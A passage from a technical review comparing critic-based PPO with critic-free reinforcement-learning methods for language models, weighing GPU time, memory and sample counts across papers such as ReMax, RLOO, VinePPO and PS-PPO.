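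The critic took fewer resources to train than a standard one because its full-attention layers stayed frozen during reinforcement learning. It also received information that the actor didn't: the reference answer and a worked solution on mathematics, and the grading tests and target state on terminal tasks. Removing this information on mathematics made little difference to test averages, which stayed within 0.3 points, although the critic then explained only 53% of the variation in rewards at the last token, instead of 97%. Wei and colleagues did not repeat this check on terminal tasks, where the tests and target states may be much more useful to a critic, and many users won't have them.

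### ReMax: an extra response against a critic

The earlier papers that argued for dropping the critic mostly compared GPU memory and training time at a fixed number of prompts. *ReMax* has the most detailed timings. Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 33,000 samples of 512 tokens, using 80 GB A800 GPUs and the largest batch that would fit.

| GPUs | Method | Optimizer offloading | Batch size | Generation | Training | Whole epoch |
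|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | PPO | Yes | 112 | 4.7 s | 24.6 s | 2.9 h |
| 4 | ReMax | Yes | 152 | 10.4 s | 14.0 s | 2.0 h |
| 4 | ReMax | No | 96 | 9.2 s | 4.0 s | 1.8 h |
| 1 | PPO | Yes | 30 | 5.2 s | 30.4 s | 12.8 h |
| 1 | ReMax | Yes | 38 | 11.0 s | 16.7 s | 9.1 h |

The paper's main speed figure, 1.6 times as fast as PPO, compares ReMax without offloading to PPO with offloading. PPO could not run on four GPUs without offloading, so the comparison is fair for someone with exactly that hardware. When both used offloading, ReMax was 1.45 times as fast on four GPUs and 1.41 times as fast on one.

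In Li and colleagues' simple model of training time, ReMax is faster than PPO whenever generating a response takes less time than training one network on it. In their PPO run on four GPUs, generation took 4.7 seconds and training took about 12 seconds per network, so generating ReMax's extra response would take much less time than training the critic.

Longer responses have removed most of the time advantage that extra samples had over a critic. In the 5,120-token profile from *Unlocking the Critic*, the critic took 189 seconds, and a second full round of generation would take 181. If training an agent spends 80% of its time on generation, and a critic would take as long as the other 20%, a second round would take four times as long as the critic.

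The critic didn't lead to better results in the ReMax experiments. ReMax and PPO reached similar rewards over the epoch, and GPT-4 rated ReMax's answers better than the starting model's in 81.4% of 805 cases, compared with 78.3% for PPO. PPO took longer without improving more per prompt, so its critic was not worthwhile there.

Li and colleagues report a memory saving of about 46% for a 7B model. In *ESSAM* (2026), GRPO used 30% to 54% less GPU memory than PPO across seven models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The saving was smallest for the 8B model. PPO's memory use was almost identical for the 7B and 8B models, so the GPUs' capacity may have capped both PPO figures and hidden part of the saving.

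### RLOO: a comparison with a weak PPO run

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian et al.) reports no timings or GPU-hours. It argues that RLOO and plain REINFORCE need fewer resources because they keep one fewer model in memory. Its results still show whether the critic saved any samples, since several of the methods used one response per prompt and the same number of steps.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer. Pythia 6.9B summarized forum posts, and both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B answered as a helpful assistant.

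| Method | Baseline | Summaries | Assistant, Pythia | Assistant, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Critic, no bootstrapping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | Running average of all rewards | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, two responses | Other response | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, four responses | Other three responses | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

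PPO came last in every column, but the Llama run looks more like a failed run than a fair test of PPO. PPO's answers there averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO. The critic did not save samples in that run, but better settings might have avoided the problem.

The vanilla policy gradient tests the critic as a baseline more cleanly, because it trains a critic but uses the full reward of the response, without bootstrapping or clipping. REINFORCE, with no critic and no extra responses, did at least as well on all three tasks. So in these runs, a learned baseline saved no samples over REINFORCE's running average, which takes almost no compute. The comparison isn't exact, because REINFORCE also treats the whole response as one action, while the vanilla method works token by token.

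RLOO outperformed REINFORCE but used more generated responses. Increasing the number of responses per prompt from two to four raised RLOO's score by 3.7 points on summaries and 1.9 with Llama, but lowered it by 3.9 with Pythia. Without timings, we can't tell whether the gains were worth the extra GPU time.

The batches were also fairly large for such short answers. The summary runs collected 512 responses at a time and trained on 256 per update, and the Llama runs used 2,048. If the pattern Wei and colleagues found also holds for learned reward models, a critic would have helped little at those batch sizes.

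### VinePPO: many more samples, fewer steps

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaced the critic with far more samples than a group needs, and still finished sooner than PPO. It estimates the value of a partial solution by having the actor continue the solution several times and averaging the rewards. By default, it samples nine continuations from each reasoning step and uses them only to compute advantages.

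For a solution with ten equal steps, the continuations would contain about as much text as 50 full solutions. Yet a training step took at most twice as long as PPO's with DeepSeekMath 7B, and at most five times as long with RhoMath 1.1B. The continuations run in parallel, and the actor doesn't train on them.

| | DeepSeekMath 7B | RhoMath 1.1B |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer steps than PPO to reach PPO's best accuracy | 2.8 times | 9 times |
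| Less time than PPO to reach it | 1.51 times | 3.0 times |
| Average slowdown per step that these imply | 1.9 times | 3.0 times |

The break-even rule is reversed here because the critic makes each step faster. The critic would be worth keeping only if VinePPO slowed each step by a larger factor than it reduced the number of steps. VinePPO did not slow the steps that much with either model.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained every method on the same number of responses, 64 per question over the whole run. PPO also sampled eight responses per question at a time, so it didn't have the advantage of covering more questions that it had in the runs by Wei and colleagues. The continuations don't count toward the 64, so the wall-clock comparison is the more useful one. Kazemnejad and colleagues ran both methods on the same hardware and tuned the settings for PPO, so poor tuning probably doesn't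 explain the result.

The VinePPO paper also examines why the critic helped so little. Given five possible next steps for the same partial solution, the critic picked the best one only slightly more often than chance, even though it explained 70% to 90% of the variation in rewards, which would normally count as good. At most about 65% of its predictions were within 0.05 of the true value, estimated by averaging over 256 continuations, compared with 70% to 90% for VinePPO. The critic's errors grew toward the end of a solution, where the text differs most from its training data.

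A critic can thus be accurate enough to tell easy problems from hard ones and still be nearly useless for telling good steps from bad ones. The group mean of eight responses already indicates how hard a question is. With one response per prompt, as in the PPO runs by Wei and colleagues, only the critic provides this information, which may be why a critic saved so many more responses there.

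## How far can the cost of critics and of samples be cut?

A critic that needs less GPU memory or time can lower the break-even ratio from about 1.5 to 1.1 or less. At 1.1, the critic breaks even if training without it would take 10% more responses. The measured savings from spending less time on samples are smaller. They shorten training by 11% to 27% in the timings below, and often help runs with a critic too. When each sample takes less time, a critic usually has to save more responses to break even.

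Santacroce and colleagues timed critics that need less memory or compute, as did Li and colleagues in *Unlocking the Critic*. Zhai and Wang timed faster ways to generate samples, and so did Zhao and colleagues. Xi, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Jet-RL*, used lower-precision arithmetic for both generation and training.

| Change | Source | Model and hardware | Compared with | Time saved | Effect on quality |
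|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four models share one network | Santacroce and colleagues | 7B, A100 | PPO with LoRA | 65% (18.75 to 6.47 s per response) | Win rate 50.7% to 55.5% |
| Critic frozen after earlier training | Li and colleagues | 4B, 8 A100 | PPO | 28% (582 to 421 s per step) | Accuracy 41.8% to 41.1% |
| Unpromising groups stopped early | Zhai and Wang | 7B, 2 RTX 6000 Ada | GRPO | 10.7% | Success rate up 2.5 points |
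| Actor spread over more GPUs late in generation | Zhao and colleagues | 8B, 8 H100 | GRPO in verl | 27% (172.5 to 125.6 s per step) | None expected |
| 8-bit generation and training | Xi and colleagues | 8B, H100 | 16-bit training | 14% | Accuracy down 1.1 points |

### LoRA and shared networks

With LoRA, a 7B critic takes 14 GB plus its small added matrices, called adapters, instead of 112 GB.

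Because the main weights stay frozen, several models can share them. The actor is identical to the reference model when its adapters are switched off, and the critic is likewise identical to the reward model it started from. Santacroce and colleagues found that sharing the weights this way saved about 20% of memory without lowering quality. Their full method, Hydra-PPO, merges the two remaining networks into one, with an output layer for text, another for scores, and separate adapters for the actor and critic. Developers must first train both output layers on the same ranked responses.

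Hydra-PPO reduced the memory for the models from 53.2 to 15.9 GB per GPU. A version that also shared adapters between the actor and critic took 14.3 GB, so separate adapters for the critic added only about 1.6 GB.

The 65% time saving came from the freed memory, not from less work on the critic. The extra space let each GPU process four responses at once instead of one, which cut inference from 17.23 to 4.88 seconds per response. Update time stayed about the same, at 1.52 and 1.59 seconds. A system that already generates large batches would gain much less.

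LoRA saves less computation than memory, since it removes only about a third of the training operations. If the actor also uses LoRA, its training computation falls by the same proportion, so the critic's share hardly changes.

Sharing the adapters as well reduced the update time to 0.38 seconds, since one pass trained both the actor and the critic. But when GPT-4 compared answers from all the methods, this version won only 46.5% of the time on average, while Hydra-PPO won 55.5% and the shared model before PPO won 48.5%. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that combining the actor and critic makes PPO less stable.

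Separate networks did better with a smaller model, OPT-1.3B, where ordinary LoRA had a win rate of 56.6% and Hydra-PPO had 52.3%. A small network may not have enough capacity for both tasks. None of the experiments included PPO with full training, so they don't show how much accuracy the critic loses through LoRA itself.

In SAPO (2026), a method that Wei and colleagues cite, the critic also shares most of its network with the actor. If, for example, the two models shared 30 of 36 layers and a single pass trained the shared part, the critic would add about a sixth of its usual time and memory. The risk, which Santacroce and colleagues ran into, is that changes that help one task can harm the other.

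### Smaller critics and one prediction per response

Asymmetric PPO pairs a large actor with small critics. Based on timings from Mei and colleagues, the break-even ratio for a 7B critic is 1.10 with a 70B actor and 1.34 with a 7B actor.

A small critic may predict less accurately, however. It doesn't need to save as many responses as a large critic to offset the memory and time it uses, but it may also save fewer.

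SPPO instead reduces the number of predictions. Its critic predicts one value per response, and must use only the prompt to keep the gradient unbiased. It therefore doesn't have to process the response, which is usually most of the text. If prompts make up a tenth of the tokens, the critic's computation falls by about 90%.

A 4B critic that reads only 300 tokens per response still needs 64 GB for its training state, because its number of parameters has not changed. It also cannot tell a good step from a bad one within a response. That may matter little, because in control experiments by Wei and colleagues, most of the critic's benefit came from using it as a baseline.

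### Freezing a trained critic

RFPO, the method in *Unlocking the Critic*, takes both the baseline and the reward from a frozen critic. With rewards of 0 or 1 and no bootstrapping, a PPO critic learns to predict the probability that a response will be correct, so Li and colleagues can use its prediction at the last token in place of a verifier. A response gets a reward of 1 if

$$v(x,y) - b(\ell) > \tau$$

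and 0 otherwise. Here v is the critic's prediction, b(ℓ) is a correction for the response's length ℓ, and τ is a threshold. Li and colleagues fitted the correction and the threshold on 512 responses, and the rule agreed with the verifier on 93.4% of them.

The length correction matters because the critic gave long responses lower scores, even among responses with the same outcome. In a run that used the raw prediction as the reward, responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps, and validation accuracy fell by 17 points. With the correction but no threshold, accuracy on AIME 2026 peaked at 29.2%, above PPO's best of 25.0%, and then fell to 16.2%. With the threshold, raising a response's score further brings no benefit once it has passed.

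Li and colleagues took the critic from the end of an 800-step PPO run on 563,200 responses with verifier labels, and the starting policy for later runs from step 700 of the same run. The 800-step run took 939 GPU-hours, including 38 for validation. A later 300-step run took 281 GPU-hours with the frozen critic and 388 with a critic still in training, so freezing saved 107 GPU-hours.

How quickly this saving repays the preparation depends on how much of the 939 GPU-hours counts as a cost of the critic:

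- If all of it does, the critic needs nine runs, because 939 / 107 is about 8.8.
- If the starting policy needed its 700 steps anyway, only the last 100 count. At the speed of the later PPO runs, these take about 129 GPU-hours, so two runs are enough.

This compares RFPO only with PPO. The runs generated eight responses per prompt, which is enough for GRPO. Based on the earlier profile, removing the critic would reduce a run to about 262 GPU-hours, 19 fewer than RFPO, with no critic to prepare. With the same number of responses, a frozen critic therefore never saves GPU-hours compared with GRPO, so preparing one is worthwhile only if it reduces the number of responses needed or replaces a slow or expensive verifier.

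The critic must also stay accurate when developers reuse it. Its ranking of responses did not decline significantly over 310 steps of normal training, but its threshold for giving a reward became too lenient. The share of responses that received a reward was up to 1 percentage point above the true success rate at the start and about 5 points above it at the end. All the policies in this test came from one 4B model, so the results don't show whether the same critic would work with a different model.

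The effect on accuracy is hard to judge because there was little left to gain. Averaged over four tests, the starting policy scored 40.0%, PPO reached 41.8% and RFPO reached 41.1%. Each score comes from a single checkpoint, and three of the tests have only 30 or 40 problems each. The earlier run had raised the score from 35.5% to 40.0%, so most of the improvement came before the stage in which RFPO uses fewer resources.

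A frozen critic can also save generation time by scoring unfinished responses. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half of the responses were unfinished. RFPO averaged 47.6% validation accuracy and took 264 GPU-hours, while PPO with the same limit averaged 46.6% and took 327 GPU-hours. PPO with a limit of 5,120 tokens averaged 48.3% but took 388 GPU-hours. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, almost no response finished, and validation accuracy fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

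### How many responses a cheaper critic must save

The 5,120-token profile, with 390 seconds per step for everything except the critic, gives a common basis for comparing these options.

| Critic for a 4B actor | Critic's time per step | Critic's training state or weights | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, fully trained | 189 s | 64 GB | 1.48 |
| Adapters on the actor's frozen network | 151 s | Adapters only | 1.43 |
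| A tenth of the actor's size | 43 s | 6.4 GB | 1.11 |
| Frozen, after earlier training | 38 s | 8 GB | 1.10 |
| Full size, reads only the prompt | 19 s | 64 GB | 1.05 |

Only the times for the full and frozen critics come from measurements of this run. The adapter row is calculated from the operation count, assuming the actor also uses LoRA. The small-critic row uses the share of time that Mei and colleagues measured with a 70B actor. In the last row, prompts are assumed to make up a tenth of the text.

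Shared adapters nearly eliminate the critic's memory use but leave most of its computation, while a critic that is given only the prompt nearly eliminates the computation but still uses most of the memory. Someone with two GPUs may therefore prefer adapters, and a laboratory with hundreds may prefer the prompt-only critic.

### Stopping responses early

The simplest way to reduce the compute spent on sampling is to avoid generating responses that will not contribute to training. In GRPO, these are the groups whose responses all get the same reward.

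Zhai and Wang look for such groups in ALFWorld after 10 of the 30 turns. For each pair of attempts, they count how many actions they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other, then divide by the length of the longer sequence to get a distance between 0 and 1. If the average distance within a group of eight is below 0.12, the attempts have nearly all taken the same path, so the system stops them and drops the group from the update.

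In a test on 100 stored groups, this rule selected 21, including 17 of the 39 that ended with identical rewards. Stopping those 21 groups would have saved 14% of the generated text. A perfect rule could have saved at most 26% at that point, because a third of each attempt was already complete.

In training, the rule shortened runs by 10.7% on average over four random seeds. Success on 50 held-out tasks rose by 2.5 points, or little more than one task. This improvement could plausibly be real, since the share of responses with zero advantage fell from about 40% to 28% and the gradient became 1.16 times as large, but 50 tasks are too few to confirm it.

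This saving mainly helps critic-free methods. A critic-based run with one response per prompt has no group to compare.

A critic could in principle stop individual responses that it predicts will fail. To test how early their frozen critic can predict failure, Li and colleagues measured how often it ranked a correct response above a wrong one.

| Tokens read | Responses to different problems included | Responses to the same problem |
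|---|---|---|
| 256 | 96% | 53% |
| 1,024 | 97% | 60% |
| 2,048 | 97% | 65% |
| 4,096 | 98% | 84% |

After 256 tokens, the critic could recognize hard problems but was barely better than chance (50%) at telling which attempt at a problem would succeed. By the time it could tell, 62% of the responses had already finished. An early forecast is therefore more useful for choosing prompts than for deciding which attempts to stop.

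### Choosing which prompts get more responses

Adaptive allocation keeps the total number of responses fixed and gives more of them to prompts that have not yet produced both a success and a failure. For example, suppose there are 16 responses to split between two questions, and the actor solves one half the time and the other 5% of the time.

| Allocation | Expected number of questions with mixed rewards |
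|---|---|
| 8 responses each | 1.33 |
| 4 for the easier question, 12 for the harder | 1.33 |
| Switch to the harder question once the easier has mixed rewards | 1.49 |

The unequal split alone gains almost nothing here. The improvement comes from checking the rewards during sampling, because the easier question needs only three responses on average to produce both outcomes.

Moradi Kalarde and colleagues turn this idea into a general method, AdaRoll-GRPO. After each response, it uses the number of responses and correct answers so far to choose the next question. The true success rates are unknown, so the method keeps a probability distribution for each one and updates it with every result. It computes the best choices for all possible counts before training and stores them, so each lookup takes almost no time. Moradi Kalarde and colleagues report better results than ordinary GRPO with the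 same number of responses, across several models and datasets.

AdaRoll-GRPO could save time only by needing fewer steps, because it does not make each step shorter. Checking rewards one at a time also conflicts with efficient decoding, which requires many responses in progress at once. A fast implementation would have to allocate responses in rounds, and each extra round adds a wait for that round's slowest response. Prompts that receive only two or three responses get a less precise baseline.

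### Training on part of the text

A system can also generate all of its responses but train on only a subset, such as those with the most varied rewards. In the 5,120-token profile without its critic, scoring and training on half of the responses would save about 102 of 393 seconds, or 26%. The system still spends time generating the responses it discards, so if an agent run spends 80% of its time on generation, the same selection saves at most 10%.

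*PS-PPO* (Hwang and Kim, 2026) keeps every response but trains only on its beginning. Hwang and Kim found that the chance of success often settles well before the end of a response, so later tokens carry less information. Despite its name, PS-PPO uses group baselines instead of a critic.

For each response, PS-PPO draws a random cutoff H and runs the training passes only up to that token. Cutting every response short would normally bias the gradient against later tokens. PS-PPO corrects this by giving more weight to tokens that it keeps less often:

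$$\hat{G} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \frac{1}{\xi_t}\, g_t$$

Here g_t is the gradient from token t, and ξ_t is the probability that the cutoff falls at or after that token. If a token has a one-in-four chance of inclusion, its gradient counts four times as much when it is included. The update is the same on average as with the full response, but noisier. To limit the noise, PS-PPO estimates where the outcome is still uncertain and keeps those tokens more often.

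Hwang and Kim trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with eight responses per prompt and kept an average of 128 tokens per response. They compared PS-PPO with DAPO, which trains on the full responses. The times below exclude generation, and accuracy is the average of MATH500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

| Length limit | DAPO, training time | PS-PPO, training time | Reduction | DAPO, accuracy | PS-PPO, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
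| 1,024 tokens | 3.23 s | 1.77 s | 45% | 37.3% | 38.3% |
| 2,048 tokens | 4.93 s | 2.02 s | 59% | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| 4,096 tokens | 7.78 s | 2.39 s | 69% | 42.2% | 42.1% |

Peak memory fell by 15% to 17% at the shortest limit because shorter passes store fewer activations. Going further, to an average of 64 tokens, reduced accuracy across six tests from 37.9% to 34.0%.

PS-PPO shortens a whole step by a smaller percentage than it shortens the actor's update, because generation takes as long as before. If it cut the update time by 45% in the 5,120-token profile, a critic-free step would be 18% shorter. In an agent run that spends 80% of its time on generation, the step would be at most 9% shorter.

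### Faster decoding

Several methods generate the same number of responses in less time. Most target the end of generation, when the GPUs are almost idle because only a few long responses are unfinished.

Drafting, also called speculative decoding, uses a small model to propose several tokens at a time. The actor checks all of them in one pass and keeps those that fit its own probabilities, so the output follows the same distribution as it would without drafting. RLHFSpec applies this to RLHF. In the earlier example, a single response needs 14,000 more tokens at 15.37 milliseconds each, which takes 215 seconds. If each round of drafting and checking took 20 milliseconds and yielded three tokens on average, the same text would take about 93 seconds. The gain is smaller with a full batch, because the GPU has less spare capacity for checking tokens that it may reject. The actor also changes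 during training, so a draft model that isn't updated will propose fewer acceptable tokens.

Zhao and colleagues' system, PAT, changes how many GPUs hold each copy of the actor. When 128 responses are in progress, a pass takes 24.41 milliseconds with two GPUs per copy and 30.87 with eight. With one response left, eight GPUs are faster, at 9.64 milliseconds instead of 15.37. PAT therefore starts with small groups of GPUs and merges them when it predicts that the time saved will exceed the switching time. A switch took 5.5 seconds on A40 GPUs, compared with 59 seconds for restarting the inference engine.

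On H100 GPUs with a limit of 24,000 tokens, PAT cut generation time from 134.3 to 87.9 seconds per step. The comparison is fair in that the baseline was verl with the best fixed arrangement for each setting. However, Zhao and colleagues averaged only the steps in which at least one response reached the limit, which is where PAT helps most. On A40 GPUs, throughput rose by 5% to 27%, with smaller gains at shorter limits. Accuracy should stay the same because PAT doesn't change the distribution of responses or the update rule.

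SortedRL, by Zhang and colleagues, gives the inference engine more prompts than the engine can process at once, stops generating when enough responses are finished, and trains on those. Unfinished responses either start again or continue with the new weights. No new prompts enter until the current set is complete, so long responses cannot be postponed indefinitely. SortedRL reduced the idle share of generation from 74% to under 6%.

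In a test on logic puzzles, SortedRL reached the same score with 41% fewer samples. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this to batches that progress from short responses to long ones, which tend to be harder. SortedRL therefore changes what the actor learns from, so its gain doesn't come only from speed. Zhang and colleagues used it with PPO and with Reinforce++, which takes its baseline from the whole batch. It would suit GRPO less well, because a group's short responses would have to wait for its long ones.

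### 8-bit arithmetic

Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the weight data that each decoding pass has to read. Xi and colleagues found that this sped up generation by only 10% to 12% for an 8B model on one GPU, but by 26% to 29% for a 14B model. Spreading a model over more GPUs reduced the gain because communication then took up more of the time.

Many frameworks generate in 8-bit precision and train in 16-bit precision. The two versions of the actor then assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, and the differences accumulate over long responses. In six comparisons with limits of 8,000 or 16,000 tokens, two of the mixed-precision runs failed to converge, and the other four lost 2.9 to 10.3 points of average accuracy.

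Jet-RL uses the same 8-bit calculations in generation and in the forward pass of training. All six runs converged, with average accuracy between 3.0 points lower and 2.0 points higher than with 16 bits. For the 8B model, the work outside generation became 1.41 times as fast, a larger speedup than for generation. The whole step became only 1.16 times as fast, as expected if generation takes about three-quarters of the time.

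### How cheaper samples change the break-even ratio

Faster decoding saves the same number of seconds per response with or without a critic. The critic's own time doesn't change, so it adds proportionally more to the shorter step. The table applies the measured savings to two earlier examples, the 5,120-token mathematics profile and an agent run in which generation takes 80% of the critic-free time.

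| Saving | Methods that benefit | Mathematics | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.48 | 1.20 |
| Generation time down 35%, as with PAT | Both | 1.58 | 1.28 |
| 8-bit generation and training, as with Jet-RL | Both | 1.43 | 1.16 |
| Actor training time down 45%, as with PS-PPO | Critic-free | 1.82 | 1.32 |
| Total time down 10.7%, as with early stopping | Critic-free | – | 1.34 |

These projections are rough because each saving comes from a different model and system. The 8-bit row also assumes that a critic trains as well in 8 bits as the actor does, which the Jet-RL experiments did not test. If it does, 8-bit arithmetic slightly favours using a critic over extra samples, because it speeds up training more than generation.

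PS-PPO has a large effect only if just one of the two methods uses it. Its reweighting doesn't require a group baseline, so a run with a critic could also train its actor on sampled prefixes. The ratio for mathematics would then be 1.59 instead of 1.82.

Faster generation hardly affects the choice between a critic and extra samples when the critic uses few resources. In the mathematics profile, the ratio for a frozen critic is 1.10 with ordinary decoding and 1.12 when generation time is cut by 35%.

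The savings also overlap. Drafting, PAT and SortedRL all use GPU capacity that would otherwise sit idle while the last responses finish, so adopting one leaves less to gain from the others. Asynchronous training removes much of the same idle time. Jet-RL and PS-PPO reduce other parts of the work, so their savings are more likely to add to those from better scheduling.
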